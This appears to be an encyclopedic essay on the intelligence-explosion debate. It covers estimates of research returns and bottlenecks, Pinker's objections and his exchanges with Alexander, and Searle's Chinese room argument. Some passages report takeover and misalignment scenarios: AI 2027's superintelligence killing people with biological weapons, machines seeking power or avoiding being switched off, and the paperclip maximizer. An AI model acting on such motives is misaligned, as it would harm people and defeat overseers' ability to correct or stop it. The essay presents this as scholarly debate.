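Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, has argued that the size and speed of computers have limits, so self-improving machines would only reach the same end point somewhat sooner. Thorstad adds that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits risk overheating, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

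Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite growth. He replies that evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the highest intelligence that physics allows, and that his argument needs only enough generations to reach superintelligence. In the worked example with β at 0.5, a ceiling at a thousandfold improvement would remove only the last month or so of the 41 months. A ceiling at twice human ability would leave too little growth to call an explosion. The strength of the objection therefore depends on where the limit lies, and neither side has a good estimate. The limits on chips also matter less if the gains come from software that makes better use of the same hardware.

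### Estimates for AI software

Recent work concentrates on software because AI companies can use a better program almost at once, while better hardware requires new factories. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect that once AI reaches expert level, one large developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided the AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. The article's many co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

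In most of these studies, A is the efficiency of software, or how little computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. Defining A this way partly solves the problem of scale, because if running one AI researcher takes half as much computing as before, the same computers can run two, so R rises in step with A.

Researchers can't measure λ and β separately, because A has no natural unit, but they can estimate the ratio r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives his own estimate and collects others by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

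| Type of software | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. Tadepalli's figure compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the staff of leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. These rates are so close that a modest error in either could put the figure below 1.

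Chan and colleagues read such estimates as preliminary evidence for an explosion. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all the research, and if nothing else slowed progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the same formula and relies on the study by Erdil and colleagues, calls the evidence inconclusive but considers hyperbolic growth plausible enough to prepare for.

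The estimates may also be too high because AI companies acquired far more computing power over the same years that they hired more staff. If larger experiments produced part of the gain in efficiency, comparing efficiency with staff alone gives researchers too much credit for the gain, and r would be lower when computing power stays fixed. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help to separate the effects of staff and computing power.

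### Tasks that machines cannot do

So far the formula has assumed that AI does all the research. Thorstad, drawing on the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, argues that one slow component can hold back a process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process runs only ten times faster.

Tadepalli builds this objection into his model. He criticizes earlier models for treating enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one, as though some number of first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing does on those tasks. In his model, some tasks always remain for people, though their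 share keeps shrinking, and the numbers of researchers and computers stay fixed.

An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing for the tasks it can already do, but the speed at which people do the rest still limits overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, with less computing for each.

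How much the human tasks hold back research depends on whether extra work on other tasks can make up for them. If it can't, a human share of one-tenth limits research to ten times what people could do alone, as in Thorstad's example. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370 times. Either limit rises as the human share falls.

Tadepalli estimates how fast that share falls from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of length and that the longest tasks follow a regular statistical distribution. Each time that length doubles, AI automates about 60 per cent of the work that remained for people. On this basis he puts the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the required 1, and those for efficiency at only 1.07. The result would surprise anyone who expects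 the tasks that machines can't do to be the main obstacle. But it depends on length being what makes a task hard for AI. A short task that requires unusual judgement could stay with people much longer.

He then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs, and in another 37 per cent efficiency alone fell short. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past development. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest had one. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

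### Computing power, experiments and time

Tadepalli's model covers the computers that run AI researchers but not those that train new models or test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can, a growing AI workforce can keep research accelerating on the same computers. If thinking and experiments are complements, as drivers and lorries are, more thinking soon stops helping and the feedback loop dies out.

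Whether a software explosion is possible seems to depend on how large useful experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must. Some improvements that look good in a small model may fail in a large one. However, researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so.

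Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced their reliance on this text by training models on their own successful attempts at problems. This method suits AI research fairly well because a computer can test many changes quickly, but it suits biology less because living things take time to grow. AI could therefore improve rapidly at designing AI and much more slowly at medicine.

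A new frontier model can also take three months or more to train. If each generation doubled capability and needed a run of that length, the doubling time could never fall below three months. Capability would still grow sixteenfold a year, but the growth would be exponential, without the ever shorter doublings of an explosion. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training or finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. There is no direct evidence yet of how much time this could save.

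## Pinker's case that there is no reason to expect a singularity

Most of the dispute about an intelligence explosion concerns rates of growth. Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard, has the more basic objection that there is "not the slightest reason" to believe in a singularity. He wrote this in 2008, when the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked a number of scientists and technologists about the idea.

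Pinker rejected the singularity itself in 2008, but since 2015 he has mainly opposed the fear that intelligent machines will enslave or exterminate people. An argument against one of these ideas may not apply to the other, because machines could speed up change beyond anyone's understanding without hurting anybody, and a fairly limited machine could do great harm.

### From 2008 to 2026

In a one-paragraph reply in 2008, Pinker wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. He listed what futurists had promised when he was a child: domed cities, commuting by jet pack, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. He added that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

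In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay for the website Edge, Pinker (2015) also distinguished intelligence from goals: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thought the fear of computers running amok was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Many people had expected the Y2K bug, a date fault, to cripple computers in 2000.

*Enlightenment Now* (2018) has a fuller version of the argument, which Pinker adapted for Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. There he accuses people who fear AI of confusing intelligence with motivation and of treating intelligence as a limitless power that can solve any problem. He repeated much of this in an essay on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had explained purpose in terms of feedback. He then defended his views in a 2020 podcast discussion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and in a 2022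 exchange with another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson.

His latest opponent is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth, but he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander soon answered in writing. In November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

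Four arguments run through these texts.

### Failed forecasts

The oldest of them is about evidence:

1. The fact that people can imagine a technology is no evidence that it will arrive.
2. Many technologies that people confidently forecast never arrived.
3. The case for a singularity consists of the same sort of imagining.
4. So there is no reason to expect a singularity.

The first two premises are true. The third is fair to some writers, such as those who expected computer networks to become intelligent on their own, but unfair to Good, who gave an argument in 1965. Chalmers's more careful version appeared two years after Pinker's reply, and the estimates of returns to research came later still. Any of this reasoning may be mistaken, but a critic has to say which step fails, and listing predicted technologies that never arrived, such as jet packs, doesn't do that.

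A list of failed forecasts also can't show how often forecasts fail. Measuring that would require collecting forecasts before learning how they turned out, then counting the successes as well as the failures. Pinker partly concedes this when he writes that experts have also "comically dismissed" advances that soon happened.

In the same essay, Pinker gives a better argument, because it gives a cause. He says a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but that nobody is likely to build one because the "sustained technological and economic motivation" will probably never exist. Companies want devices that drive cars or predict epidemics, and these need not duplicate a person, just as the car did not have to duplicate the horse. This would explain why nuclear cars and underwater cities never came, since few people wanted to pay for them. The argument also makes a testable prediction,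 which has gone badly. Several large companies now openly try to build machines that outperform people at most intellectual work, and the leading ones have been more than doubling their staff each year.

Pinker also complains that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another", in a March 2023 passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He made the same point later that year in an interview with Quillette, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023). He argued that if ten things can happen tomorrow, each of these can lead to ten more, and each of those to another ten, then nobody should have much confidence in any particular sequence.

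With three such stages there are 1,000 sequences, and if all are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 per cent. This low probability is a strong objection to a detailed story like *AI 2027*. But different sequences can produce the same outcome. If 300 of the 1,000 lead to machines that do most research, the probability of that outcome is 30 per cent. The intelligence explosion is also an outcome that many sequences could produce, so its critics need to show that most sequences don't lead to it.

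Other critics look at where belief in the singularity comes from. The philosopher John Gray says the singularity echoes myths in which a world-changing event interrupts history, and the newspaper columnist Alex Beam compared it to the Rapture, when, in some Christian teaching, believers rise to heaven. In his essay on Wiener, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker similarly compares warnings about technology to Old Testament prophecies of punishment for a decadent age.

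The resemblance is real, especially in Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines, but it does not settle whether the belief is true. A man may believe that a comet will return because he longs for the end of the world, and it will still return if astronomers have calculated its orbit correctly. The comparison is a reason to check the evidence more carefully than usual, since people tend to be lenient with arguments for what they hope, and can be just as lenient with arguments against what they fear.

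### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker's next argument concerns what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a person. In the Popular Science version he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", by which he means separate pieces of software, each with its own knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain field. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. Computers may have some of the same ones, lack others, and have still others that people lack, such as those for simulating the climate. His argument runs:

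1. Intelligence is a collection of abilities, each of which works on some problems and not on others.
2. Forecasts of superintelligence treat it as a single quantity, which rises from animals to people and from people to machines.
3. There is no such quantity.
4. So the forecasts have no clear meaning, and nobody can extrapolate from past growth in intelligence to a superintelligence.

He therefore calls the question of when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence" nonsensical, and he told Quillette that nobody knows what it would mean for a machine to be 100 times smarter than Einstein.

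The general factor in intelligence tests, which psychologists call *g*, is an obvious difficulty for this view. People who do well with words also tend to do better than average with numbers and shapes, so a single number can capture much of the difference between people's scores. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, an email exchange with Pinker, Hanania wonders whether the long quarrel over *g* has led people to imagine a single scale that ranks animals, humans and machines. Pinker accepts that *g* exists, but he says that it describes how people differ from each other. It is a pattern of correlations, not a power that could be multiplied by 100.

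Alexander replies that the common-sense meaning of "more intelligent" is good enough. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, he writes, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He cites studies that find something like a general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and birds. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets, often without special training in either.

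He also recalls a joke paper from 2017, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a person because size is not one quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but little substance. Yet a cruise ship is larger than a person, so a vague word can still apply clearly to extreme cases.

The joke is a good answer to the claim that "smarter than people" means nothing, but it works because the ship exceeds a person in every dimension. Alexander agrees that AI doesn't yet, since today's systems beat people at many things and lag behind them at others. He expects machines to keep improving until they surpass people even at what machines do worst. That requires every important ability to keep improving, which a general factor in past test scores doesn't guarantee. Scores may rise together partly because developers have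 enlarged the models, added data and improved the training at the same time. A missing ability that developers don't know how to train, or that nobody has thought to test, would not show up in the correlation.

The explosion argument survives even if Pinker is right about the gadgets because, as Chalmers had noted, it does not need intelligence to be a single quantity. Skill at AI research would be enough, and a machine could have it without being able to charm a mate or bring up children. But Pinker's argument can limit the consequences we should expect. An explosion in one skill would leave the others to improve at their own pace, and if research depends on several gadgets, the slowest to improve could hold back the rest.

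Pinker also exaggerates what his opponents believe. He writes of "God-like omniscience and omnipotence", and the critic Phil Torres, in a passage reprinted in *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, complained that Pinker attacks "a small village of straw men" in the 2018 chapter. Torres seems right on this point, because Good's argument requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, which is far short of knowing everything.

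### Knowledge has to come from the world

Pinker's remarks about experiments do more damage to the singularity than anything else he has written, because they concern speed:

1. To solve problems in the world, a machine needs knowledge of the world.
2. It can get new knowledge only by observing and experimenting.
3. Observations and experiments take as long as the events they study.
4. So faster thinking does not bring knowledge at the same faster rate, and no machine can reach omniscience just by improving itself.

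Pinker contrasts a real machine with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. A real machine has to learn about one field after another, and Pinker says its pace depends on how fast events unfold in the physical world. In his words, "Understanding does not obey Moore's Law." For example, a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter who designed it. Pinker adds that reading the whole internet would not be enough, because it holds a finite amount of data.

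He adds an argument about hardware from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. Even if a superintelligent AI thought of a faster processor in an instant, someone would still have to manufacture it, which takes a chip factory, a great deal of energy, and materials from all over the world. Pinker concludes that without human cooperation the AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

This is a good reply to Kurzweil, who imagined machines that think a million times faster and make a century of progress in an hour. Much of what people count as progress, such as new medicines, power stations and houses, involves waiting for things to grow, cure, dry or arrive. Thinking a million times faster would barely shorten those waits, though better planning could make some of them unnecessary.

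It is less effective against an explosion confined to AI software. A computer can test a change to a program in seconds or hours, and a mathematician can check a proof without observing anything. Naam's point about factories doesn't apply if the gains come from better programs on existing chips. Nobody can hurry a single experiment, but a laboratory with more researchers can run many at once and choose them better. The need for human cooperation is not a serious obstacle while companies expect to profit from supplying it.

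Some AI experiments, such as training a large new model, do take a long time, but growth limited by training runs could still be very fast. Pinker told Quillette that the idea of a system reaching omnipotence "in infinitesimal time" is a fantasy. He is surely right, but a singularity requires only that change become too fast for people to follow, which could happen over months or years. To rule out that slower version, Pinker would need to show how much of AI research is spent waiting for experiments, and he gives no figure.

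### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker is best known for an argument about motives. Its premises are:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
2. That ability does not determine what the goal is.
3. People want to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains.
4. Engineers design machines, so machines need not have that wish.
5. So there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want to take over the world.

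In 2015 Pinker accused people who predict disaster from AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why they never imagine that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents. In 2018 he compared a designed AI to the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, obliging creatures that cleverly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

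Many of the people he criticizes accept the second premise. They reply that machines with very different goals might find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, so a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. That reply is about whether machines would supplant people. Neither it nor Pinker's argument settles whether a singularity will happen. An intelligence explosion needs a machine that pursues the goal of designing better AI. Its owners would deliberately give it that goal, even if it had no desire for power.

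Pinker also responds to the fear that a machine with no desires of its own could do harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction. The usual example is an AI that is told to make paper clips and turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but stupid enough not to test it, and a machine that can transmute elements but can't understand what its users meant. He says that weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

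Pinker quotes Russell in support, who observed that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", just "building bridges". But Russell thinks AI is not yet that kind of engineering, because its usual method is to give a machine a fixed objective, which the machine will pursue even if this harms whatever people forgot to include. This was their main disagreement in 2020.

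Three years later, in the Quillette interview, Pinker moved some way towards Russell. He explained that developers train a neural network by reducing the error between its output and a target, and that the resulting method is "smeared across billions of connection weights" where nobody can read it. He said a network with a single goal might well pursue it stupidly, and he hoped for hybrid systems with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect. If he is right about such networks, a system can solve hard problems without being able to weigh goals. Safety then depends on which kind of system companies build, and so far they have mostly built larger networks.

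### How his expectations have fared

In 2015 Pinker joked about forecasters that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been". Taken literally, that means 2030 to 2040, so nobody can yet call it wrong. He also wrote that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", but later progress has counted against that claim. By 2018 he was himself listing systems that could caption photographs and beat people at Go, though he described each as an "idiot savant" that could hardly cope with a problem it was not built for. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle most tasks that people can, although DeepMind's founders had started the company in 2010 with that aim.

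Language models then did what the idiot savants could not. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, while Pinker and several others were more impressed by its blunders. They disagreed about whether larger models of the same kind would keep improving until they could do all the intellectual work that people do. The psychologist Gary Marcus had found, for example, that such models could not correctly count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another.

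Alexander reports that he expected larger models to overcome such failures and that Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could add two and one. Alexander says that in 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander now cites an internal OpenAI model that, according to the company, has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

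Alexander goes too far when he suggests that Pinker thought, at each stage, that AI would get no better. Pinker wrote in 2018 that the programs "will surely get better", and he could doubt exponential improvement without doubting all improvement. But he did repeatedly treat the mistakes of the models of the time as signs of a lasting limit, and developers repeatedly removed those mistakes within a year or two.

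He has admitted part of this. In 2023 he said that language models had become competent in grammar, including subtle distinctions, from examples alone and with no built-in rules, which he "would have guessed is unlikely". ChatGPT could tell "Tex is eager to please" from "Tex is easy to please", two sentences that look alike but differ in who does the pleasing. He still thought the models learned very differently from children, who would need some 30,000 years to hear as many sentences. When he asked ChatGPT for his biography, about a quarter of the statements were wrong.

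Pinker makes two admissions in the open letter of September 2026, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on coverage by The Decoder. He underestimated how capable language models would become, and he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. The second admission affects his argument more, because in 2015 he had called it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would fail to build in safeguards when the makers of table saws and space heaters manage it with common sense. If competing AI companies are less careful than those manufacturers, he can no longer assume that they will build in safeguards.

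According to the same report, the risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) without proper controls. His tone, at least, has changed since the 2018 text in Popular Science, in which he made fun of the fear that "Bulgarian teenagers" would brew a deadly virus or take down the internet from their bedrooms. He now favours careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he thinks talk of doom gets in its way. Alexander wants more research on AI safety too, but also international agreements to slow AI down.

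Pinker's mistakes about language models show that AI's current limits are a poor guide to its limits in five years. They do not show that a singularity is coming, and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was further off than anything Pinker wrote. The objections that depend on lists of what AI cannot do have weakened since 2018, but the point about experiments does not depend on such lists and is as strong as it was.

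### Does Pinker deny that machines have beliefs?

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle claimed that machines have no beliefs, desires or motivations. People often misattribute this claim to Pinker, but it conflicts with what Pinker has written about the mind for most of his career.

Pinker defends the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is information processing that brains do and machines could do too. In the 2015 essay, he writes that beliefs are "a kind of information", thinking is a kind of computation, and motivation is "a kind of feedback and control". His essay on Wiener describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that correspond systematically to states of the world, and reasoning as physical steps that transform these patterns while preserving the correspondence. On this account, a system has a purpose if it acts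 to reduce the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state.

These definitions don't mention neurons or living tissue. A thermostat has the beginnings of a purpose in this sense, because it registers the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns on the heating, and a chess program has much more of one. In 2018 Pinker predicted that refusing to say that machines know things or try to do things would come to look like "hominid chauvinism".

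The misunderstanding probably comes from Pinker's slogan about being smart and wanting something. When he says that people confuse "beliefs with desires", he is distinguishing two parts of a mind, and a machine could have both. He told Quillette that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals its makers program into it, and he denies only that those goals must include power or survival.

Pinker comes closest to Searle in the same interview, where he says that language models lack "a representation of facts in the world" and have only a statistical composite of words that tend to occur together. By his own definition of knowledge, this would mean that the models of 2023 had few real beliefs about people, places or events. But he is explaining why one design makes things up, not describing a limit on machines in general. He adds that such models might learn as children do if developers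 gave them video and sound and the goal of interacting with people. He also says that ChatGPT "knows" that a certain sentence is ungrammatical, and that it is a stretch to deny that language models are intelligent in some way.

Pinker is uncertain mainly about consciousness. In 2015 he wrote that the computational theory of mind can explain how a system has access to information and reports it, but has never explained why there is subjective experience. He would take the possibility of a conscious robot seriously if one asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences. On his account, a machine could have beliefs and goals even if it never asked that question.

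Pinker and Searle therefore both tell people not to fear a machine that wants to rule them, but their reasons are incompatible. Pinker thinks a machine can have goals without wanting power, whereas Searle thinks a computer has no goals at all because it only manipulates symbols. Showing that some machine really wanted something would refute Searle, but it would not refute Pinker unless the machine wanted power.

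## Searle's claim that machines have no beliefs, desires or motivations

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this claim in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* in The New York Review of Books (October 2014). He granted that someone could program robots to kill every person in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that computers would act on their own beliefs and desires to destroy us, "because the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations" (quoted by Ned O'Gorman in The Hedgehog Review, 2014).

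Searle's claim is about whether machines have mental states, not what they will be able to do. In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books, he assumed for the sake of argument that Kurzweil was right about the growth of computing power and everything computers would achieve with it. He said those achievements were irrelevant to human consciousness and cognition. Searle could therefore have accepted an intelligence explosion, if "intelligence" meant only the ability to produce results, but he would have denied that the resulting machines wanted anything.

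### The argument of the 2014 review

In separate steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some facts hold whatever anyone thinks, such as facts about mountains and molecules. Others, such as facts about money and marriage, hold only because people treat things in certain ways.
2. A person's beliefs and desires are real whatever any outside observer thinks.
3. The events inside a machine count as computation only because a conscious observer can interpret them that way.
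4. So carrying out computations does not give a machine beliefs or desires of its own.
5. A motive is real only in something conscious, and a computer is not conscious.
6. So a computer cannot set out to destroy people from its own motives.

Some facts depend on people's attitudes, so the distinction in the first step differs from the one between fact and opinion. It is a fact that a certain piece of paper is a dollar bill, but it would stop being one if everybody stopped treating it as money, even though its chemistry would stay the same. Pain is harder to classify. In a 1995 passage reprinted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), Searle says that a pain exists only if someone feels it, but that whether he has a pain in his lower back does not depend on anyone's opinion. Beliefs and desires are similar, since someone has to have them but they don't depend on an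 observer.

Searle illustrates computation with the sum 2 + 2. When he adds the numbers in his head, he is computing, whether or not anyone knows about it. When his pocket calculator does the sum, the electrical changes in it are just as real as his thoughts, but they count as addition only because people built the device and read its display as numbers. He makes the same distinction about intelligence. He is more intelligent than his dog because he can think through problems that the dog cannot solve. A calculator is "more intelligent" than he is at arithmetic only in the sense that it gives its users better results.

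He applied this to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to Searle's 1999 account, the computer examined 200 million positions a second, scored each final position on about 8,000 factors, and selected the move that led to the highest score. Its symbols stood for chess pieces only because the programmers used them that way; they could equally have stood for dance steps. Kasparov knew he was playing chess. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Searle's conclusion from the 2014 review that nothing can literally play chess if it is entirely cut off from consciousness.

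Searle added that for most purposes it doesn't matter whether a machine is conscious. A computer that flies an aeroplane well is good enough. But people who fear a malicious superintelligence attribute a motive to it, and he thought the fear made sense only if the motive was real.

The argument has a gap at the fourth step. Even if nothing in a chip counts as addition unless somebody interprets it that way, the chip's electrical activity is still there, and it might produce beliefs directly, as the activity of neurons does. Searle admitted in 1999 that he could not prove that a computer wasn't conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair wasn't. He ruled it out on biological grounds, arguing that brains cause consciousness by specific processes, and that engineers design computers to carry out the steps of an algorithm, not to reproduce those processes. That is a sensible reason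 for doubt, but he also said that scientists have very little idea how brains cause consciousness, which makes it hard to be sure what else could cause it.

A contributor to *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint. In the review, Searle compares a spell-checking program on a laptop with human thought and concludes that no computational system could have psychological states, but the comparison shows at most that a spell checker has none.

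### The Chinese room

Searle had a separate argument that no program, however complicated, could supply the missing beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about software that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one such story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. A reader knows without being told that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could give the same answer. Some AI researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

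Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the incoming papers stories and questions, and his papers answers. With good enough rules, his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese and does not know that one of his answers is about a hamburger. Searle argues that a computer running the program does the same thing he does, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

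Syntax is the arrangement of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. The man in the room has the syntax of Chinese without the semantics. An intentional state, such as a belief or a desire, is a mental state that is about something, so it needs semantics. If a program provides only syntax, it cannot by itself provide beliefs.

Searle argues that symbols in computers seem to be about things because people give them meaning. In his reply to a letter from Floridi in The New York Review of Books, he distinguishes the information in a conscious mind from the derivative information in books, computers and temperature gauges. A railway timetable is about trains because people write and read it as information about trains. On Searle's view, a chatbot's sentence about Paris also gets its meaning from people.

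The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. The philosopher Larry Hauser, in *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, objects that such intuitions depend on theory. Descartes, for example, found it just as obvious that oysters have no souls.

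Many researchers answered that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This assumes that a person must understand whatever any system inside him understands, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that reverses the intuition. Suppose that each of your neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese. They would find it absurd that their combined activity could understand English, and they would be wrong. The room shows that whoever carries out a program need not understand what it is about, but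 it leaves open whether something else in the room could.

Another proposal was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols would have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle replies by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out drive the motors, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. A program might instead simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

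The example of the pipes matters because today's language models are artificial neural networks, which have no rule book like the one in Schank's program. When Kurzweil raised such networks, Searle replied that an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that they can. A man with a pencil could therefore carry out a language model's computation by hand. For each word or part of a word it produces, a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, which would take him more than 6,000 years at one a second. His slowness doesn't refute Searle's logic, but it is a reason to distrust anyone's intuition about what such a room would understand.

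The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that the 1980 argument concerned understanding and does not directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness. Someone might hold that a robot could have desires, and consciousness like a dog's, without understanding any language. The argument in the 2014 review depends on the premise that motives require consciousness, which the Chinese room does not establish.

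Searle also had to account for beliefs that people hold without thinking of them. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle allowed for unconscious thoughts, and attributed some to Kasparov during the match with Deep Blue, but he held that an unconscious mental process must be able, in principle, to become conscious. That requirement would still exclude computers, but it makes the premise harder to defend. A stored belief can guide action without being conscious at the time, so Searle would have to explain why it counts as a belief only if it could become conscious.

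### Does computation exist only for observers?

Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer comes from his 1990 address, which circulates as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002). In the Chinese room argument, he assumes that a computer manipulates symbols and denies that they mean anything to it. In the address he goes further and says that physics contains no symbols. A computer's circuits have voltages, which are zeros and ones only because somebody assigns them that role.

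Searle argues that if a thing computes whenever someone can match its physical states to the steps of a program, almost anything computes. The wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. A large enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in the brain. Preston notes that Searle concedes less to the computational view of the mind here than in the Chinese room argument. If Searle is right, Pinker's account of thinking as information processing would not describe a natural fact.

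An obvious objection to Searle's claim that a wall could count as running WordStar is that nobody can use the wall to write a letter. A computer running WordStar responds differently to different keys. Searle agreed that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal links between states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought this would not help, because working as a computer would still require a user. He compared this to a chair-shaped object found in nature, which would become a chair only when someone used it as one.

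In his letter, Floridi suggests a better way to think about such cases. He thinks the information in a timetable is relational, in the same way that being food is. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but not on interpretation, since sand is never food, whatever people say.

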